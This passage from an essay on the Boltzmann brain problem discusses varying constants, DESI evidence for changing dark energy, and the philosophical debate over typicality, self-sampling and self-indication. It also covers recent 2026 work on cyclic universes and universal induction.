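Fading dark energy also removes the long-lived brains but leaves the brief ones, which by Page's reasoning eventually dominate in any universe that expands for ever. It would remove both kinds only if the vacuum energy later became negative and made the universe collapse before the brains could accumulate.

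There is now some evidence that dark energy is changing. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to reconstruct how the universe has expanded. Its 2025 data, combined with the microwave background and each of three supernova samples in turn, disagreed with a constant Λ by 2.8, 3.8 and 4.2 standard deviations (σ), according to *Calibration-independent consistency test of BAO and SNIa data* (2026). The largest figure fell to 3.2σ after the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its supernovae, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026).

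The statistical significance of the effect still depends on the analysis. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tries five formulas for the change and finds between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) warns that errors of a few hundredths of a magnitude in supernova brightness could matter. Physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (Truong, Aldering and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supernova survey, starting in 2027, that could pass 5σ with one year of data.

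Even a firm detection of changing dark energy would reveal little about the far future. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly -1 for a cosmological constant. In one of the fits in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), w is about -0.80 today and rising. If that trend continues, dark energy will stop driving acceleration by the time cosmic distances have grown by about two thirds. But the fit is a straight line through data about the past, and dark energy may not follow it in the future. Carlip had already noted that in many models of changing dark energy, the density eventually becomes constant, which would bring the long brains back as well.

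### Growing masses instead of growing space

Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, claims to remove both kinds of brain without any new physics. In the usual description, space expands while particle masses stay fixed. One can instead hold space fixed and let every mass, including the Planck mass, grow in proportion to the scale factor a, which measures how far space has stretched in the usual description. (This a is unrelated to the one in Carlip's appendix.) Atoms then shrink, so the distance between galaxies still grows when we measure it with a ruler made of atoms.

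In this comoving description, Shimon takes the horizon's temperature to depend only on the curvature of static space, so the temperature never changes and is zero if space is flat. The mass of a brain keeps growing, so the probability of a fluctuation falls from e^(-S) to e^(-aS). This drop more than offsets the other factors in the count, so the expected number of brains over all time comes out far below one. Shimon concludes that the comoving description is better.

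The growing masses resemble Carlip's growing proton, but Carlip's proton gains mass relative to the electron and the Planck mass, which an experiment could in principle detect. Shimon's masses all grow together, so no ratio changes, and Shimon calls the two descriptions "observationally indistinguishable". Yet the formation of a brain is an event, and changing units cannot change how many events occur. If one description has infinitely many brains and the other has none, either the descriptions are not equivalent or one of the counts is wrong.

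In the calculation for brief brains, the difference comes from Shimon's use of a fixed duration. Shimon considers a brain that lasts a tenth of a second, whose action is its energy times its duration. In the comoving description, the brain's energy grows as a and its width shrinks as 1/a, but Shimon keeps its duration the same. Clocks made of atoms run faster as masses grow, so the comoving time taken by a thought that lasts a tenth of a second on the brain's own clock should also shrink as 1/a. With that correction, the action stays constant and Shimon's integral becomes the usual one, which is infinite.

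Long brains return for a similar reason. The action for a long brain is the ratio of its energy to the thermal energy kT. A thermometer measures kT relative to the energy levels of atoms, so if its readings are the same in both descriptions, the comoving temperature must grow with the masses. The ratio then stays fixed, as it does in expanding space.

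## 2007 to 2026: what the reply means for counting observers

Carlip does not argue that the constants drift, and answers "Presumably not" to the question of whether our existence as observers implies that they do. He sorts the known solutions into three classes: dark energy changes, our universe tunnels to a different state before Boltzmann brains accumulate, or masses and forces evolve. Each class contains many incompatible possibilities. Tunnelling could lead to a universe with a different Λ, or to one where the Higgs field no longer gives electrons their mass. Evolving forces could make brains rarer, or could make protons and neutrons unstable, leaving nothing to build a brain from. Even if we knew that something prevents Boltzmann brains, we would not know which of these it is.

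Carlip's reply challenges the premise that the laws and constants never change, and its lesson is to be cautious about any argument that needs present physics to hold exactly in the very distant future. Our data support ΛCDM as a description of the past 13.8 billion years, but short-lived Boltzmann brains would begin to accumulate only after some 10^52 years, roughly 10^42 times as long. As long as the drift does not change Λ, a theory with fixed constants and one with Carlip's drift fit every measurement so far equally well, but the first predicts endless Boltzmann brains and the second practically none. We can still prefer fixed constants because they are simpler, but the prediction of endless Boltzmann brains then depends on that preference rather than on the data.

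Page had concluded from our orderly experience that the universe will probably decay soon. Carlip's alternatives to decay block that inference, but not the weaker conclusion that something must prevent Boltzmann brains. The weaker conclusion depends on the premise that we should expect to be typical observers.

### The dispute over typicality

In April 2007, a month after Carlip's first version, James Hartle and Mark Srednicki attacked that premise in *Are We Typical?*. In one of their examples, as Carroll retells it, biochemists become convinced that life had an even chance of arising in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if it did, a trillion intelligent Jovians would be alive today. Humans would then make up less than 1% of the solar system's intelligent observers. If we treat ourselves as randomly drawn from all these observers, the fact that we are human lowers the chance that Jovians exist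 from 50% to under 1%, even though nobody has searched for them.

Hartle and Srednicki therefore split a cosmological theory into two parts. One describes the universe, and the other, which they call a xerographic distribution, gives, for each observer in it, the probability that we are that observer. Our orderly experience counts against a universe full of Boltzmann brains only if the distribution gives all observers equal probability. The same universe is consistent with our experience if the distribution places us among the ordinary observers.

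Page replied that July in *Typicality Defended* and restated the case in December. He argued that if we test a theory only by the chance that our observation occurs somewhere in it, we can't use observations to distinguish between theories of a large enough universe, because almost every possible observation occurs somewhere in each. Page imagines one theory that predicts a single instance of observation A and a million of observation B, and a second that predicts the reverse. Seeing A should favour the second theory. Page gets this result by requiring each theory's probabilities for all possible observations to add up to one, so that seeing A favours the second theory by about a million to one.

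Carroll objects to placing ourselves among the ordinary observers for a different reason. Such a distribution depends on whether our memories of an orderly past are accurate, which nobody inside the universe can check. *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* (Maggiani 2025) appeals to a principle called Center Indifference. If two observers in the same possible universe both fit all your evidence, you should give equal probability to being either one. Both possibilities involve the same universe, so neither can be simpler or explain more. The principle applies to brains with exactly our memories but not to the Jovians, because we know that we are not Jovians.

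Gott (2008), in *Boltzmann Brains*, also defends typicality, but counts only intelligent observers, those who could ask whether they are Boltzmann brains. If we counted all conscious perceptions, as Page once favoured, we might have to wonder why we are not ants, of which the Earth has about 10^15. Gott mentions Carlip's varying constants as a possible solution, along with vacuum decay, fading dark energy and a cyclic universe in which the present acceleration ends after perhaps a trillion years.

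Gott's own solution keeps both the constants and Λ fixed. The heat of de Sitter space depends on each observer's horizon, so two observers who pass each other at high speed detect different particles and would disagree about whether a brain is there. Gott holds that only the particles an actual detector registers are real. In his view, an observer could take a real photograph of a thermal brain but could not be one.

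Tunnelling could also create brains that every observer agrees exist. Gott argues that ordinary observers outnumber these, because tunnelling can also start new inflating regions, each of which produces infinitely many ordinary observers. Like Boddy and colleagues, Gott disputes the premise that fluctuations amount to observers, and his solution depends on a contested view of what is real in a quantum vacuum.

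### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Like Davenport and Olum, Gott suggests a waiting test, in his case counting to ten. Carroll explains why such tests fail. In a universe of random fluctuations, almost everyone who remembers having just counted to ten is a fluctuation whose false memory formed along with its brain. The same is true of astronomers who remember checking that the microwave background was still there. We therefore cannot treat "I am not a Boltzmann brain" as data.

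Carroll rejects brain-dominated theories for another reason. If such a theory is true, our knowledge of physics, including the measurements that led us to the theory, most probably fluctuated into our heads, so anyone who accepts the theory loses the reason for accepting it. Carroll calls this cognitive instability, a term he borrows from the philosopher David Albert. He recommends that cosmologists give such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it, and then modify ΛCDM until the problem goes away. Drifting constants would be one such modification, but Carroll's rule is much stronger than Carlip's caution, because it excludes a possible future before anyone has looked at the evidence.

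Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion. Suppose you swallow a pill and then read on the bottle that the drug makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you cannot trust your reading of it, so the belief seems to undermine itself. But suppose you also know that the bottle is accurately labelled and that your eyes are reliable unless you have taken this drug. If you hadn't taken it, you would have correctly read some other label, so your experience is evidence that you did. This inference works even if the experience is inaccurate, because it depends on which hypothesis makes the experience likely.

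In a realistic case, several odd explanations are possible, such as a mislabelled bottle, a different drug or failing eyes. You should become confident that something odd is going on without settling on one of them. According to Maggiani, Elga draws the same conclusion about Boltzmann brains. Elga favours the possibility that our universe does not contain them, even though our evidence would ordinarily indicate that it does. Carlip's drift is one way that could be true.

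Maggiani also recounts an objection from an earlier draft of Elga's paper. Suppose we build machines that will create vast numbers of deceived observers if and only if a nuclear war begins. Carroll's rule gives almost no probability to a world in which most observers are deceived, so once the machines were built, we would have to be nearly certain that no nuclear war would ever happen. Building machines cannot justify that certainty, so a prior of zero seems far too strong.

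### ΛCDM as an effective theory

Maggiani proposes instead to treat ΛCDM as an effective theory, which is reliable within a certain range and needs a deeper theory, which Maggiani calls a completion, beyond it. Maggiani regards quantum field theory as effective in this sense. Another example is a theory that describes a solid as continuous. It works well at large scales but gives infinite answers if applied down to zero length, so physicists stop the calculation at about the size of an atom, 0.1 nanometres. This is safe because the small-scale details affect large scales only through a limited number of quantities, which experiments can measure.

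The case for treating ΛCDM the same way is that it undermines its own evidence only when extrapolated far beyond anything we can observe. Brains also never dominate in some candidate completions of the model. Besides vacuum decay and a future collapse, Maggiani considers dark energy that grows until it tears apart galaxies, atoms and finally spacetime. On this view, cosmologists can keep using ΛCDM for the universe they observe without believing what it implies about the extremely distant future.

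Maggiani's argument is close to Carlip's lesson, although Maggiani does not cite Carlip or discuss drifting constants. The comparison with solids is weakest because a continuous theory of solids produces infinities, a mathematical sign that it has failed, while ΛCDM has no such trouble in the far future. Maggiani's only sign that ΛCDM fails is the damage that Boltzmann brains do to our evidence. Carlip's calculation would help by adding a separate reason for distrust, since a drift in the constants too slow to detect is enough to reverse the prediction.

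Maggiani concedes that although each brain-dominated theory may be improbable, there could be many of them, and together they might be quite probable. To be confident that we are not Boltzmann brains, we may also need to give the whole group a low prior probability, which Maggiani does not claim to justify. The proposal also would not help if we sampled many nearby brains in exactly our own mental state and all of them seemed to be Boltzmann brains. The limits of ΛCDM would not reassure us in that case.

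### One example under different rules

How far this caution helps depends on how we reason about our place among observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were drawn from all possible observers, which makes a theory more probable the more observers it predicts.

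In an invented example, fixed constants and drifting constants start at even odds. Either way, the universe contains 10^11 ordinary observers, exactly one of whom has your evidence. If the constants are fixed, it also contains 10^60 Boltzmann brains, and one in 10^40 of them, or 10^20 in total, shares your evidence.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we ask how likely a random observer is to have your evidence. If the constants drift, the chance is 1 in 10^11. If they are fixed, it is 10^20 divided by 10^60, or 1 in 10^40. Your evidence therefore favours drift by 10^29 to 1.

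The self-indication assumption first favours fixed constants by 10^49 to 1, because a universe with fixed constants has 10^49 times as many observers. Your evidence then favours drift by 10^29 to 1, as before, which leaves fixed constants ahead by 10^20 to 1. This is the ratio between the numbers of observers in the two universes who share your evidence.

Carroll would restrict self-sampling to observers with exactly your data. Everyone in that class has the same evidence, so the odds between fixed and varying constants stay even. Counting alone therefore gives no reason to reject fixed constants, even though you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain if the constants are fixed. This is why Carroll turned to cognitive instability.

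| Rule | Odds given your evidence | Chance that you are a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling from all observers | 10^29 to 1 for drift | about 1 in 10^29 |
| Self-sampling from observers with exactly your evidence | even | about 1 in 2 |
| Self-indication | 10^20 to 1 for fixed constants | almost 1 |

Carlip's caution affects the starting odds on drift. Under self-sampling from all observers, drift would end up ahead by 10^23 to 1 even if you gave it only a one-in-a-million chance at the start. Under self-indication, you would have to favour drift by more than 10^20 to 1 at the start to keep it ahead. In the real problem, the number of brains grows without limit if the constants are fixed, so under self-indication no finite starting odds would be enough.

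The example also supports Carlip's "Presumably not." We can add the possibility that the vacuum decays before any brains form, again with 10^11 ordinary observers, one of whom has your evidence. Under self-sampling, your evidence raises the probabilities of decay and drift by the same factor, so it favours both over fixed constants but gives no reason to prefer drift to decay.

Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Self-sampling leads to the Jovian result and to the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably die out soon. Self-sampling also depends on who counts as an observer. Carroll argues against self-indication by citing Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who rules out a theory without any experiment because a rival theory predicts more people.

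Maggiani adds that, under self-indication, a medieval peasant who looked at an oddly shaped cloud would gain overwhelming support for a universe full of Boltzmann brains. Since this problem has little to do with modern cosmology, Maggiani sets self-indication aside. This is reasonable in a paper about cosmology, but it means the effective-theory view is little help to anyone who accepts self-indication.

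### Brain counts in 2026

Cosmologists still use Boltzmann brains to constrain their models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani, 2026) describes a universe that repeats itself exactly. They assume it has a finite number of independent quantum states and that the differences between its energy levels are all whole multiples of one tiny unit. Such a universe returns to its starting state after a fixed period. If that state is highly ordered, each cycle contains a Big Bang and ordinary observers, followed by a long, nearly empty phase in which Boltzmann brains can form.

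For ordinary observers to outnumber the brains, the period cannot be longer than about e^(10^66) years. Without this requirement, it could be as long as e^(10^122) years. The limit is so high because the model covers only a single horizon volume, so the growth of space does not add to the count of brains. But the limit assumes that brains form at a constant rate throughout, which is the kind of extrapolation Carlip warned against. Carroll and colleagues also admit that they have no idea why the energy levels should follow the required pattern.

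Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) reject such constraints in an appendix to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a paper on the theory of machine learning. They argue that the problem comes from how we reason and not from any particular cosmology. If you start by treating every possible state of the universe as equally likely, you will expect the order around you to dissolve at any moment, because most of the states that fit your evidence are disordered everywhere else. This is true even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains.

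Knowing the laws of physics would not help much. Even with a gigabyte of blank memory, your observations could rule out at most a gigabyte's worth of disorder, far too little to establish that large-scale structure exists. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that we need a bias from the start, and they recommend universal induction, which gives more probability to patterns that a short computer program can produce. An observer who reasons this way expects tomorrow to resemble today, even in a universe known to be full of Boltzmann brains, so the number of brains in a cosmological model is no reason to reject it.

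In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a theory of reality that would support this conclusion. Müller proposes that you are a pattern of information and not any particular piece of matter. On his view, the ordinary observer and the Boltzmann brains that share your pattern represent you equally well, so it is a mistake to ask which of them you are. In his theory, universal induction determines what you are likely to experience next, however many brains exist. If Müller is right, Boltzmann brains pose no problem even if every constant stays fixed forever. McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, objects that the theory leaves unclear what an observer is, and therefore what the theory's probabilities apply to.
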